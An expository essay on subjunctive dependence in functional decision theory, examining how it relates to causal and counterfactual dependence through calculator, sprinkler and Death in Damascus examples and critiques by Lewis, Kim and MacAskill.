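# Subjunctive dependence: how it includes causal dependence, and why correlation does not establish it

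## Correlation, causes and counterfactuals: the background

Subjunctive dependence is a concept from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, distinguish it from both causal dependence and statistical correlation. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the Earth. Someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each. Both work, so both show 7336, and a person who reads one display can be nearly certain what the other shows, although no signal has passed between the calculators.

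Two calculators can show the same number for different reasons. If a wire connected them, one could be copying the other, but there is no wire here. They might agree because the same factory made both, yet a calculator of a different design, built by people who had never heard of that factory, would also show 7336. Two broken calculators could also show the same wrong number by luck. The displays match in all these cases, so we can't tell the cases apart from the match alone. Distinguishing them requires some terms, mostly from statistics and the philosophy of causation.

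### Correlation, counterfactuals and causes

Two variables correlate when learning the value of one changes the probabilities of the other. In symbols, A and B are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), and correlate otherwise. A rooster's crow correlates with sunrise, so hearing it is a reason to expect daylight, but the crow does not cause the sun to rise. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, uses the rooster to separate inference from causation, and adds that probabilistic inference always works in both directions. A correlation by itself therefore has no direction. If P(B | A), the probability of B given A, is higher than P(B), then P(A and B) is higher than P(A) × P(B), and dividing by P(B) shows that P(A | B) is higher than P(A).

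B depends counterfactually on A if B would have been different had A been different. For example, a commuter whose alarm failed overslept and missed the train, but would have caught it if the alarm had gone off. Yudkowsky and Soares use a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill to show how much counterfactual dependence can differ from correlation. If we learned that a sensible person took the $1, we would guess that she had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. Her choice may therefore be a sign that she did well. But if she in fact took the $100, she would have been poorer had she taken the $1 instead, with everything else unchanged.

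Causal dependence is the dependence of an effect on its cause. The usual test is to intervene by setting the supposed cause from outside and seeing whether the supposed effect changes. David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in the textbook section *Probabilistic Causal Models*, call X a direct cause of Y if intervening on X, with all other variables held constant, can affect Y. In their example, flipping a light switch changes the light. Someone who finds the room dark will infer that the switch is probably down, but making the room dark by unscrewing the bulb gives no information about the switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably external causal process with no essential connection to human action, so a power surge could qualify.

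Counterfactual and causal dependence usually occur together, and nobody would bother to distinguish them for the alarm clock or the light switch. The central question for subjunctive dependence is whether counterfactual dependence can hold without causal dependence.

### Seeing and doing in a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The standard small example appears in Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, a survey by the computer scientist who did most to develop the method. The season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and sprinkler each influence whether the pavement is wet. No arrow runs straight from season to pavement, because the season makes pavements wet only by way of water. The graph amounts to a claim about probabilities:

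P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler)

Any joint probability can be written as a longer product of this kind, so the shorter product makes a substantive claim only by leaving terms out. As Yudkowsky points out, leaving the season out of the last factor is a claim that observation could refute.

A teaching sheet on the sprinkler network, *Exercise*, gives all the probabilities for nearly the same graph, with the sky (cloudy or clear) replacing the season and grass replacing the pavement. Half of all days are cloudy. On a cloudy day, the probability of rain is 0.8 and the probability that the sprinkler is on is 0.1. On a clear day, they are 0.2 and 0.5. The grass stays dry if there is no rain and the sprinkler is off. It gets wet with probability 0.9 if only one of them waters it, and with probability 0.99 if both do.

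Suppose a passer-by sees the sprinkler running. It runs under cloud on 5% of all days (0.5 × 0.1) and under a clear sky on 25% (0.5 × 0.5), so only one sprinkler day in six is cloudy. Hence

P(rain | sprinkler on) = 1/6 × 0.8 + 5/6 × 0.2 = 0.30

Now suppose the passer-by turns the sprinkler on without looking up. A hand on the tap is no evidence about the clouds, so the chance of a cloudy day stays at one half:

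P(rain | do(sprinkler on)) = 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.50

The "do" is Pearl's notation for an intervention. To calculate an intervention's effect, we delete every arrow into the variable it sets, drop the matching factor from the product (here the sprinkler's dependence on the sky), fix the variable at its new value, and recompute. Variables downstream may change in probability, and all others keep their old probabilities. Rain, for example, has probability 0.50 both before and after someone turns the sprinkler on. The ground does depend on the sprinkler, and its probability of being wet is nearly the same whether the passer-by sees the sprinkler on (0.93) or turns it on (0.95).

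Seeing wet ground raises the probability of rain from 0.50 to about 0.71, but emptying a bucket of water over the ground leaves it at 0.50. Yudkowsky uses this difference to test three hypotheses that could each explain the observed correlation: rain wets pavements, wet pavements bring rain, or pink rabbits inside the hollow Earth cause both. Pouring water on the pavement and seeing no rain follow rules out the second. Seeding the clouds and then finding the pavement wet rules out the third.

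The sky also illustrates screening off. C screens off A from B if, once C is known, learning A does not change the probability of B. On a day known to be cloudy, the probability of rain is 0.8 whether the sprinkler is on or off, so the sky screens off the sprinkler from rain and they are no longer correlated. Both a common cause and the middle link of a causal chain screen off in this way, which is why *Probabilistic Causal Models* warns that observation alone cannot tell the two patterns apart. Knowing a common effect does the reverse, making independent causes correlated. Sprinkler and rain are independent given the sky, but on a cloudy day when the ground is known to be wet, the probability of rain is about 0.98, and it falls to about 0.81 if the sprinkler is also known to have been on, since the sprinkler already accounts for much of the wetness.

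Pearl points out that a graph of this sort need not be causal if it only records which variables are independent of each other. Its arrows can then follow an order unrelated to causes. Reading the graph causally also requires assuming that each variable depends on its parents through a stable mechanism, which stays the same when someone changes a different mechanism. This assumption is easy to grant for the sprinklers, but it is hard to see what one would change in the calculator case, since pressing a different key or cutting the power in Paris does not alter what 6288 + 1048 equals.

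### Functions, algorithms, computations and machines

A mathematical function pairs each input with exactly one output. Addition, for example, pairs 6288 and 1048 with 7336, but it doesn't specify how to calculate the result. An algorithm is a procedure for calculating it. The one children learn in school goes column by column: 8 + 8 is 16, write 6 and carry 1; 8 + 4 + 1 is 13, write 3 and carry 1; and so on. Another algorithm computes the same function by completely different steps, starting at 6288 and counting up 1048 times.

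Yudkowsky also distinguishes an algorithm from a fully specified computation. An algorithm is a template whose output depends on its inputs. For example, "multiply by X" has no definite output until someone supplies both X and a number to multiply. Filling in every blank gives a computation, such as 678 × 987, which always has the same output. He insists on this distinction because confusing the two leads to paradoxes.

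Implementation is the relation between a physical system, such as a calculator or a clerk with a pencil, and the function it computes. The system can fail to compute the function correctly. For example, a cosmic ray may flip a bit in a calculator's circuitry and make it show 7337 for 6288 + 1048, but the sum is still 7336. What the calculator shows is therefore a physical fact that could have been otherwise, unlike the sum itself.

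A type is a general kind, and a token is one physical occurrence of it. The word "rain" is a single type, and each printed copy of it is a token. The answer to 6288 + 1048 is also a type, and the digits on one calculator screen in Paris are a token of it. Tampering with the Paris screen changes that token but doesn't affect a calculator in Tokyo. If the answer itself had been different, it is natural to say that both screens would have shown something else, even though the answer could not have been different. Yudkowsky and Soares take these terms from the philosopher Charles Peirce and use them to distinguish their theory from the causal one. A causal reasoner imagines changing the token "my action", while a reasoner who follows their theory imagines changing the type.

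### Where the term comes from

The theory has its roots in a 2010 manuscript by Yudkowsky, published by the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he and Soares wrote the 2017 paper). He had already sketched it in a blog post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Both texts start from a gap in ordinary causal graphs. Someone who has inspected every transistor in two calculators, but has not worked out the sum they are computing, still expects the displays to match, and a graph of physical events alone cannot represent that expectation. Yudkowsky proposed adding a logical node, which stands for the output of the computation, and letting an agent represent its own decision with the same kind of node.

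Under functional decision theory, the 2017 successor, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function, the mathematical function that takes its beliefs and goals to an action. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two players who reason in exactly the same way and sit in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, that player gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, which ranks acts by their effects, each player should defect because neither can affect the other's move. An agent who follows functional decision theory treats both moves as outputs of the same function and cooperates. The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice. The theory therefore needs a relation broader than causal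 dependence, since neither player's move causes the other's, but narrower than correlation. In the sprinkler example, rain is more likely on days when the sprinkler is off (0.59 against 0.30), but a gardener who acted on that correlation would leave the sprinkler off to bring on rain, which would not work.

The word "subjunctive" was in use for something close to this a decade earlier. In 2006 the computer scientist Gary Drescher published *Good and Real*, a book on choice and ethics in a deterministic universe. Clark (2006), in a review also titled *Good and Real*, reports that Drescher posits a "subjunctive means-end relation", a link between an action and a desired state of affairs that involves no causation. Drescher explained the idea in a talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009). His example assumes determinism and defines a property P, which a past state of the universe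 has if and only if the laws of physics lead from it to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. Raising his hand now causes nothing a billion years ago, but if he had kept it down, the universe's state at that time would have lacked P. He also compares predicting a fellow reasoner's choice to predicting someone's answer to a sum by adding the numbers oneself.

So the term was not new in 2017, and Yudkowsky and Soares list Drescher's book among the forerunners of their theory. Leslie (1991) had already used "quasi-causing" for a person's relation to whatever their exact double does in another half of the universe. On this view, a person could have a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. Leslie and Drescher both describe a relation from a person's act to some other state of affairs, whereas in the 2017 definition the behaviour of each system depends on a function that both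 compute. The shared function comes from the extra node in Yudkowsky's graphs. Drescher called his own theory a modified form of evidentialism, which ranks acts by how good the news of them would be, and in the same talk he said that Yudkowsky and his colleagues might be converging on something more rigorous.

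## How causal dependence fits under subjunctive dependence

Under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, if two physical systems compute the same function, "their behaviors 'subjunctively depend' upon that function". In the calculator example, the systems are the machines in Paris and Tokyo, the behaviour is what each screen shows, and the function is addition, applied to 6288 and 1048.

Strictly speaking, each machine depends on the function and neither depends on the other. But Yudkowsky and Soares explain in a footnote that they could have described decision-makers as depending on each other, and that they bring in a logical object only to keep the exposition simple. They take no position on what computations, universals and logical objects are. Someone who believes that numbers exist outside space and time can accept the definition, and so can someone who thinks that talk of functions is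 just a handy way to describe machines. But if functions may be only a way of talking, "depend" cannot mean that addition pushes the calculator into showing 7336. The paper instead gives the word its meaning through examples.

One of these examples supports the claim that causal dependence is "a special case" of subjunctive dependence. A scribe watches the calculator in Paris and writes down its output, so what she writes depends causally on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that it also depends subjunctively, because if the calculator had shown something different, she would have written something different.

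This argument fits awkwardly with the definition just before it. The calculator adds, but the scribe only needs to copy, and she could copy the digits as shapes without knowing what a plus sign means. It is therefore hard to find one function that both compute. Her dependence also rests on a counterfactual conditional, which the definition does not contain. She depends on an event on a screen in Paris, while the definition concerns dependence on a function. Finally, her note depends on the screen and not the reverse, whereas the two calculators are on an equal footing.

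*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Chris_Leong, 2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, offers a looser reading, on which two decision processes depend subjunctively when they involve the same calculation. This can happen causally, as when one person works out a sum and tells another the answer, and both act on it. It can also happen without any causal link, as when someone predicts a decision. The scribe passes this test, since her note involves the sum even though she never did it. But on this reading causation is only one way for a calculation to be involved in two places, and some causal dependence, such as a window breaking because a stone hit it, involves no calculation.

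### Two ways to close the gap

There are two obvious repairs. One, the graph reading, is to accept that the one-sentence definition doesn't cover every case, and to count every arrow in a graph of physical and logical nodes as subjunctive dependence. The other, the function reading, is to keep the definition but broaden "compute" so that every effect computes a function of its causes.

The paper's later, more formal pages support the graph reading. There Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a graph of the "logical, mathematical, computational, causal, etc. structure of the world". They add that Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but that nobody has yet done this for "other kinds of subjunctive dependence". The word "other" implies that causal dependence is one of them.

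On the graph reading, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence partly by stipulation, because subjunctive dependence is defined to include both causal and logical arrows. The claim that Pearl's intervention works for both kinds of arrow is not stipulated and could turn out to be false. Experiments can test a causal arrow, but no experiment can test a logical one by making 6288 + 1048 equal 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it is not clear how to construct a graph with both kinds of arrow, or even whether Pearl's framework can satisfactorily accommodate one, and they call discovering the logical dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

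The function reading has something going for it as well. In Pearl's models each variable already is a function of its parents, plus some chance. The wetness of the pavement is a function of rain and sprinkler, so one could say that the pavement computes that function, and that the scribe computes the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. The cost is that everything becomes a computer. Puddles compute, and so do dented car doors, and the definition no longer separates calculators from anything else that has causes. (What it takes for a system to compute a function is a hard question even for calculators.)

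Even if the word is stretched this far, the two systems still don't share a function, as the definition requires. The scribe computes the identity function, while the calculator computes addition. A defender could reply that the scribe and the calculator together form a system that adds, taking key presses as input and producing a written answer. That helps with a scribe who copies the display. But a scribe who writes only "even" or "odd" depends on the display just as causally, and she doesn't write the sum. Or suppose that someone tampers with the Paris screen so that it shows 7337. The copyist then writes 7337 even though the correct sum hasn't changed, so her note depends on the screen rather than on addition.

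The graph reading is therefore the better repair, provided one remembers how much of the claim it makes true by choice of words.

### Changing the screen and changing the sum

With both kinds of node in one graph, it is easy to work out what changes when. Let Sum be a logical node for the answer to 6288 + 1048, and let the other nodes be physical:

Paris = Sum, Tokyo = Sum, Note = Paris, Colour = pink

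The node Colour represents the colour of the Tokyo calculator's case and has no arrows leading into it. To intervene on the Paris display, we delete the arrow from Sum to Paris, set Paris to 7337 and follow the arrows out of it. To suppose that the sum had a different answer, we set Sum to 7337 and follow the arrows out of that node.

| | Intervene on the Paris display: do(Paris = 7337) | Suppose the sum had another answer: do(Sum = 7337) |
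|---|---|---|
| The scribe's note | Changes to 7337 | Changes to 7337 |
| The Tokyo calculator's display, same sum | Stays at 7336 | Changes to 7337 |
| The Tokyo calculator's colour | Stays pink | Stays pink |

Only the note changes in both columns. The Tokyo display changes only with the sum, because the Tokyo calculator computes the same function as the Paris one but isn't affected by it. The colour changes in neither column, so if both calculators happen to be pink, their colours match without any dependence. The right-hand column relies on supposing something impossible, and we are assuming that such a supposition makes sense.

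In these three rows, whatever changes in the left column also changes in the right one. This does not hold in general, so the table alone does not establish the special-case claim. Suppose an auditor replaces the scribe. She does the sum in pencil and writes "correct" if the display agrees with her result. Tampering with the display makes her write "wrong", so her verdict depends causally on the display. But if the sum itself had been 7337, the display and her pencil result would both have been 7337, and she would still have written "correct". The change reaches her through both the display and her own calculation, and the two effects cancel. The scribe's case looks simpler because the display she copied happened to be passing on the sum.

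The claim that subjunctive dependence includes causal dependence therefore has to apply to single arrows. The arrow from the display to the verdict is in the larger graph, so the verdict subjunctively depends on the display. This does not show whether the verdict depends on a function that the calculator computes.

### The inclusion in two equations

Yudkowsky and Soares state causal decision theory and their own theory as rules for picking an act, numbered (3) and (4) in their paper:

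(3) CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

(4) FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, G her graph, x what she has observed, and V the value of the outcome. E is an expected value, and "argmax over a" picks the available act a that makes it largest. The underlined expression in (4) names a node in the agent's own model. That node represents the output of her decision function, and she need not know this output in advance.

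Rules (3) and (4) differ in which node the agent sets. She sets Act, a physical fact about what her body does, under (3), but the output of her decision function, a logical fact, under (4). The rules also handle observations differently. A causal reasoner who sees a red light conditions on having seen it, while a functional reasoner instead sets a different node, the one for her function's output given a red light. Finally, the arrows in the graph G are causal in (3) but also include logical ones in (4).

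Causal and functional decision theory use the same "do" operation, which allows the most exact statement of the claim that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. When a functional reasoner sets her decision node, the change passes to her act and then along every causal arrow that a causal reasoner would have followed. It may also pass along arrows that bypass the act.

The bypass changes the comparison for the two players who reason alike. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. Under (3), p is the same whatever the agent does, so cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. Defecting is therefore worth $1,000 more for every p. Under (4), both moves have an arrow from the same node, so the agent compares only joint cooperation, worth $1,000,000, and joint defection, worth $1,000.

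Without a bypass the theories agree. Yudkowsky and Soares give the condition: apart from the decision node itself, everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes it. Then

E(V | a) = E(V | do(a)) = E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲) = a))

Evidentialism ranks acts by the left-hand quantity. So all three theories give the same advice to someone alone at a vending machine who is choosing between tea and coffee, as long as the only things in her model that vary with her choice are the effects of pressing the button. This result does not require causation to be a kind of computation. A functional reasoner gives the same advice as a causal reasoner when the act is the only thing that depends directly on the decision function.

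In Yudkowsky and Soares's graphs of Newcomb's problem, the causal reasoner has a node called "predisposition", an earlier state of the agent that affects both the act and the prediction. The functional reasoner's graph replaces that node with her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are using the simplest models that fit the problem. A fuller graph could hold both nodes, since a functional reasoner has no reason to deny that her brain had an earlier state. That fuller graph would include the whole causal graph, which the simpler one does not.

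### Causes without counterfactual dependence

The test that the scribe passes is much older than the 2017 paper. It is close to the definition of causal dependence that the philosopher David Lewis built on a phrase of Hume's in *Causation* (1973). If two distinct events c and e both occurred, e depends causally on c if e would not have occurred without c. For Lewis, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when some possible world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A and without C. It also holds by default if A is impossible, so his account can't be used to work out what would follow if a sum had a different answer.

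Lewis extends this to whole ranges of alternatives, using a barometer as his example. If the barometer is working, then for each pressure the air might have had, there is a reading it would have shown, so the reading depends on the pressure. Lewis argues that the pressure does not depend on the reading. If the reading had been higher, the barometer would have been wrong, because a fault in one delicate instrument is a smaller departure from actuality than a change in the weather. By the same reasoning, if the scribe had written 7337, her pen would have slipped, and the calculator would still have shown 7336.

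If subjunctive dependence is simply counterfactual dependence, then on Lewis's theory causal dependence is a special case of it, because he takes causal dependence to be counterfactual dependence between distinct events. Lewis also gives an example outside this restriction. The laws of planetary motion may depend counterfactually on the law of gravitation, so that a different gravitational constant would have meant different laws for the planets, but we would not call this dependence causal.

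Lewis distinguishes causation from causal dependence. Suppose a backup calculator next to the one in Paris has the same sum entered, and a sensor keeps the backup's screen dark while the main screen is lit. The main screen lights up and the scribe copies 7336 from it. Had the main screen stayed dark, the backup would have lit up and she would have written 7336 anyway. In this case, which philosophers call pre-emption, the lighting of the main screen caused her note, but the note did not causally depend on it.

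Lewis replies that one event causes another if a chain of events links them, each causally dependent on the one before. Here the middle link might be the light from the main screen reaching the scribe's eyes. That event would not have happened without the main screen. And if the light had not reached her, the main screen would still have been lit, the backup would have stayed dark, and she would have written nothing. So her note depends on the light reaching her, which depends on the screen, and the screen is therefore a cause of the note. In Lewis's view, if the light had not reached her, the screen would have lit as it did and somehow failed to have its usual effect. He rejects the objection that the main screen would have been dark, in which case the backup would have taken over.

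The reply needs a middle link, and Paul Horwich (1987), in *Lewis's Programme*, describes a case without one. Ball A hits ball B and knocks it out of the path of ball D, which would otherwise have hit B and given it exactly the same motion. No event comes between A's striking B and B's moving, so there is no chain to build. Horwich also describes a man whom Smith and Bloggs shoot in the head at the same moment. The man would have died even without Smith's shot, but Horwich thinks we would still call that shot a cause of death. Lewis had set such symmetrical cases aside because he had no firm opinion about them. Horwich answers that an analysis should give an unclear result in an unclear case, whereas Lewis's gives a definite no. Horwich concedes that these objections are not decisive. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts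 about pre-emption later led Lewis to revise the theory fairly radically.

These cases weaken the scribe's test as a guide to causes more than they weaken the graph reading. Poole and Mackworth's test for a direct cause holds everything else constant. If the backup is kept dark and the main screen is switched off, the scribe's page stays blank. The graph therefore needs an arrow from the main screen to the note, even though switching off the main screen with nothing held constant would make no difference to the note. The same test also gives an arrow from the backup to the note, so the arrows do not settle which screen was the actual cause. That is acceptable for decision theory, because someone deciding whether to unplug the main calculator needs to know that the note will read 7336 either way, and the graph shows this. The special-case claim is therefore safest as a claim about causal dependence,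 which is how Yudkowsky and Soares word it. It would be riskier to claim that every effect subjunctively depends on each of its causes.

### Which counterfactuals count

Lewis's answer to the objector rules out "back-tracking" reasoning, which revises the past to fit a change in the present. *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis 1979) explains why. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after such a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is generous, would help. Both arguments sound right while one is following them, but the second back-tracks. Lewis thinks counterfactuals are vague and some conversations allow back-tracking, but we ordinarily keep the past as it was. His theory of causation needs the ordinary reading.

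The scribe's test must also rule out back-tracking. Otherwise, we could argue that had she written 7337, the display would have to have shown 7337, and the cause would depend on its effect. Effects of a common cause would also depend on each other. Suppose a reliable sensor turns a sprinkler off whenever clouds gather, in a town where clouds always bring rain. Had the sprinkler been off on a dry day, there would have to have been clouds, and so it would have rained. A gardener who relied on a relation that included such cases would switch off the sprinkler to bring on rain, and the relation would be hard to distinguish from correlation.

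Yet the claim "If the Paris display had shown 7337, the Tokyo display would have shown it too" can itself look like a back-tracker, because it seems to go back from one screen to the sum and then forward to the other. It is false on Lewis's ordinary reading and in the left column of the table. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this backtracking by making the change at the sum.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) relies more heavily on the same manoeuvre. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He chose the city yesterday, using a perfect forecast of whether she would stay or flee to Aleppo. Levinstein and Soares hold that if she had gone to Aleppo, Death would have met her there, at least on "a very natural counterfactual". A reader who keeps yesterday fixed will disagree, since Death had already chosen Damascus. Levinstein and Soares get their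 result by changing the output of the traveller's decision algorithm, on which both her journey and Death's forecast depend, and they add that this dependence is not sensitive to time.

Lewis's own paper gives some support for this. He considers a simple method for evaluating counterfactuals, which is to keep the past as it was until just before the supposed change and then apply the laws of nature from there. He objects that the method only suits suppositions about a particular time, and cannot handle "If gravity went by the inverse cube of distance". The answer to a sum has no date either, so there is no past to hold fixed while we change it. But a traveller's choice does have a date, and it is fair to suspect that changing "the output of her algorithm" is really back-tracking from her choice. Whether that suspicion is right depends on whether the graph needs the logical node anyway, to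 represent why the calculators agree. If it does, changing that node is no more back-tracking than changing the sky in the sprinkler graph.

### Dependence without causes

In *Causes and Counterfactuals* (1973), a reply to Lewis, Jaegwon Kim argued that counterfactual dependence is much broader than causal dependence. If yesterday had not been Monday, today would not be Tuesday, but Monday does not cause Tuesday. If Kim had not written "r" twice in succession, he would not have written "Larry", but writing the two letters is part of writing the name. If he opens a window by turning a knob, the turning causes the window to be open. Kim denies that it also causes his opening the window, although he would not have opened it without turning the knob. When his sister had her first child, he became an uncle. His becoming an uncle depended on the birth, but in Kim's view the birth did not cause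 it.

Lewis has an answer to some of these examples. His definition covers only events, which may exclude days of the week, and only distinct events. He later specified that events are distinct if they have no part in common, so an event cannot depend causally on one it overlaps, even when the counterfactual is true. This excludes the "Larry" example but not the uncle example, since the birth and the becoming an uncle may happen to different people in different cities.

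Kim's best-known case of this kind is Xanthippe, the wife of Socrates. When Socrates died in prison in Athens, she became a widow at that moment, wherever she was, without any signal travelling to her from the prison. If he had not died then, she would not have become a widow then. In *Noncausal connections* (1993), first published in 1974, Kim holds that such dependencies are found throughout the web of events, and that causation is only the one that philosophers have talked about. He concludes that everything that happens might be determined even if some events have no cause.

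One can resist by denying that Xanthippe's widowhood was an event. Theopolis Institute's *Cambridge Non-Events* (2008) summarises a 1975 article in which Paul Helm argues this. Helm follows Peter Geach, who held that a real change must be a change in the thing itself. Becoming a widow changes Xanthippe's relation to Socrates but nothing intrinsic to her, so Helm concludes that it is not an event and cannot depend on one, causally or otherwise. This protects Lewis's definition, because the counterfactual no longer links two events, but it does not make the counterfactual false. Socrates had good reason to count his wife's widowhood among the things that would follow if he drank the poison, whether or not it was an event.

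Xanthippe's case is hard to classify in the 2017 vocabulary, because her widowhood is not an effect of Socrates's death and the two of them are not computing the same function. If subjunctive dependence requires a shared function, it excludes her case, but it also excludes the scribe's. If it includes all counterfactual dependence, it covers both cases, along with the planets and the days of the week, and functions no longer have a special role. On the graph reading, the answer depends on what the "etc." covers in the list of structures that Yudkowsky and Soares want the graph to contain.

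On the broadest of these options, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence, but Kim had made this point forty-four years before Yudkowsky and Soares. He wrote that causal dependency is one of several different kinds of relation that counterfactuals can express. Yudkowsky and Soares add the example of the calculators. In Kim's examples we imagine something that could have happened, such as Socrates living or Kim's sister remaining childless, whereas in the calculator example we have to imagine a truth of arithmetic being false.

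### "Logical rather than causal"

Levinstein and Soares describe subjunctive dependence in a way that does not fit easily with the claim that causal dependence is a special case of it. In their abstract, it is a notion on which several implementations of one function have identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons". "Rather than" would be an odd choice of words if the relation included causal dependence. A change of mind after 2017 does not explain the wording, because Soares and Levinstein (2017), a workshop paper with the same title, uses the same phrase, and Soares co-authored the special-case claim that same year.

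The most likely explanation is that "subjunctive dependence" is used in two senses. "Logical rather than causal" describes how the Tokyo display is related to the Paris display, but it does not describe everything in the graph that functional decision theory uses, and Levinstein and Soares do not apply it to the whole graph. A few pages after contrasting logical with causal dependence, they write that the graph resembles a causal graph "except it also captures logical influence", which implies that the graph includes both kinds.

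Their examples also go beyond the one-sentence definition. In the workshop paper, Death predicts the traveller by running a copy, or near copy, of her decision procedure, so two systems do share a function. In the later text of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death may know nothing about how she thinks and may just look her up in an appointment book that reliably lists where she will be. The entry reads "Damascus" because her procedure outputs "stay", and for Levinstein and Soares this is enough for the entry to depend on her procedure. But the book, like the scribe, carries the output of a function that it does not compute. Unlike in the scribe's case, no causal chain runs from the traveller's decision to the page.

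So the definition is too narrow even for the non-causal cases that matter most to its proponents. "Shared function" is a better name for what the two calculators have in common, and "subjunctive dependence" for the wider relation, which includes both causal and logical arrows. The appointment book also shows that we still lack an account of how things joined by a logical arrow come to match. We can give one for the scribe's note, which matches the display because light travelled from the screen to her eyes. Levinstein and Soares write that the predictions of reliable predictors depend on the decision function "somehow or other", but they don't explain further how this works for a book that merely happens to be reliable.

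## When two systems compute the same function

The match between the two calculators, unlike the one involving the appointment book, has an obvious explanation: both machines add. This explanation assumes there is a fact about which function each machine computes. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that no such fact exists.

MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land that shows a minus sign exactly when we would not expect one, so it answers 2 + 2 with −4. If the sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and displays its negative, and the two machines run different algorithms. If a minus sign on its screen instead means that the number is positive, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. In his view, all we really have is two physical processes,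 and whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret what they display.

If MacAskill is right, functional decision theory often gives no definite advice. Suppose someone predicts an agent's choice by simulating her. Whether the simulation runs her algorithm depends on how its symbols are read, so what she should do depends on an arbitrary choice of reading. MacAskill writes about algorithms where Yudkowsky and Soares write about functions, but his objection also applies to functions, because adding two numbers and giving the negative of their sum are different functions.

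### What the minus sign changes

Electronics has a simpler case of the same kind. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate whose output voltage is high (1.0 to 1.5 volts) if both inputs are high, and low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) otherwise. The gate computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if high voltage stands for "false". Neither labelling is privileged, so they conclude that it is indeterminate which of the two the gate computes. They still regard the relation between input and output voltages as an ordinary scientific question. Some gates also compute the same function under either labelling, such as a gate that turns high into low and low into high, which computes "not" both ways.

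MacAskill's foreign calculator is more like the "not" gate than it looks. Suppose we reverse the meaning of the minus sign on the keys as well as on the screen. Someone who presses 2 + 2 has then entered −2 and −2, which add up to −4, but the "−4" on the screen now means 4. The machine still gives the negative of the sum. To read it as an ordinary adder, people would have to use the sign one way on the keys and the opposite way on the screen. A country could adopt that convention, so the objection still holds, but it relies on an odder convention than the example suggests.

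A defender can also reply that how people read a screen cannot change what a machine computes. On this view the calculators compute different functions, since one pairs 2 + 2 with "4" and the other pairs it with "−4". But the foreign one computes the ordinary one's function and then negates the result, so both depend on addition. We could equally say that the ordinary calculator computes the foreign function and then negates the result, since each answer fixes the other whichever function we call basic. In the graph we can write Ordinary = Sum and Foreign = −Sum. If we suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 7337, the displays change to 7337 and −7337. They would change in the same way if we had built the graph around the negative sum.

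The two displays can depend on one logical node even if we never settle whether the machines compute "the same" function. A simple translation between their answers is enough. It must be simple because a sufficiently elaborate translation could pair the ripples in a puddle with the answer to any sum. One sensible requirement is that we can state the translation without already knowing the answers. Someone who knows the rule about the minus sign and reads 7336 in Paris can tell what the foreign calculator shows without adding anything, but she would have to do all the sums before she could write the key for the puddle.

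Abram Demski, who defends functional decision theory, is less confident in his comments on MacAskill's post, where he calls the indeterminacy a big challenge. But he thinks we need a fact about which computation is running even outside decision theory, since whether an organism is suffering seems to him to depend on the computations it runs. He also points out that Bayesians already live with some indeterminacy, because nothing objective fixes the probabilities they use to describe a decision problem, though he grants that more indeterminacy is worse. The appeal to suffering will only persuade people who already accept a computational view of the mind, and the older version of MacAskill's objection attacked that view.

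### The rock and the wall

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and answers it. One example uses a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Outside influences keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. If "A" is defined to cover all the states the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" to cover the rest, then the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input. The philosopher Oron Shagrir reports a similar claim by John Searle,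 that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar.

Chalmers replies that implementation requires more than the right sequence of states on one occasion. If the system were in a state that counts as A, however it got there, it would have to go into one that counts as B. The rock fails this test, because in slightly different weather it would have gone into some other state. An automaton also has rules for states that never come up on a given run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those.

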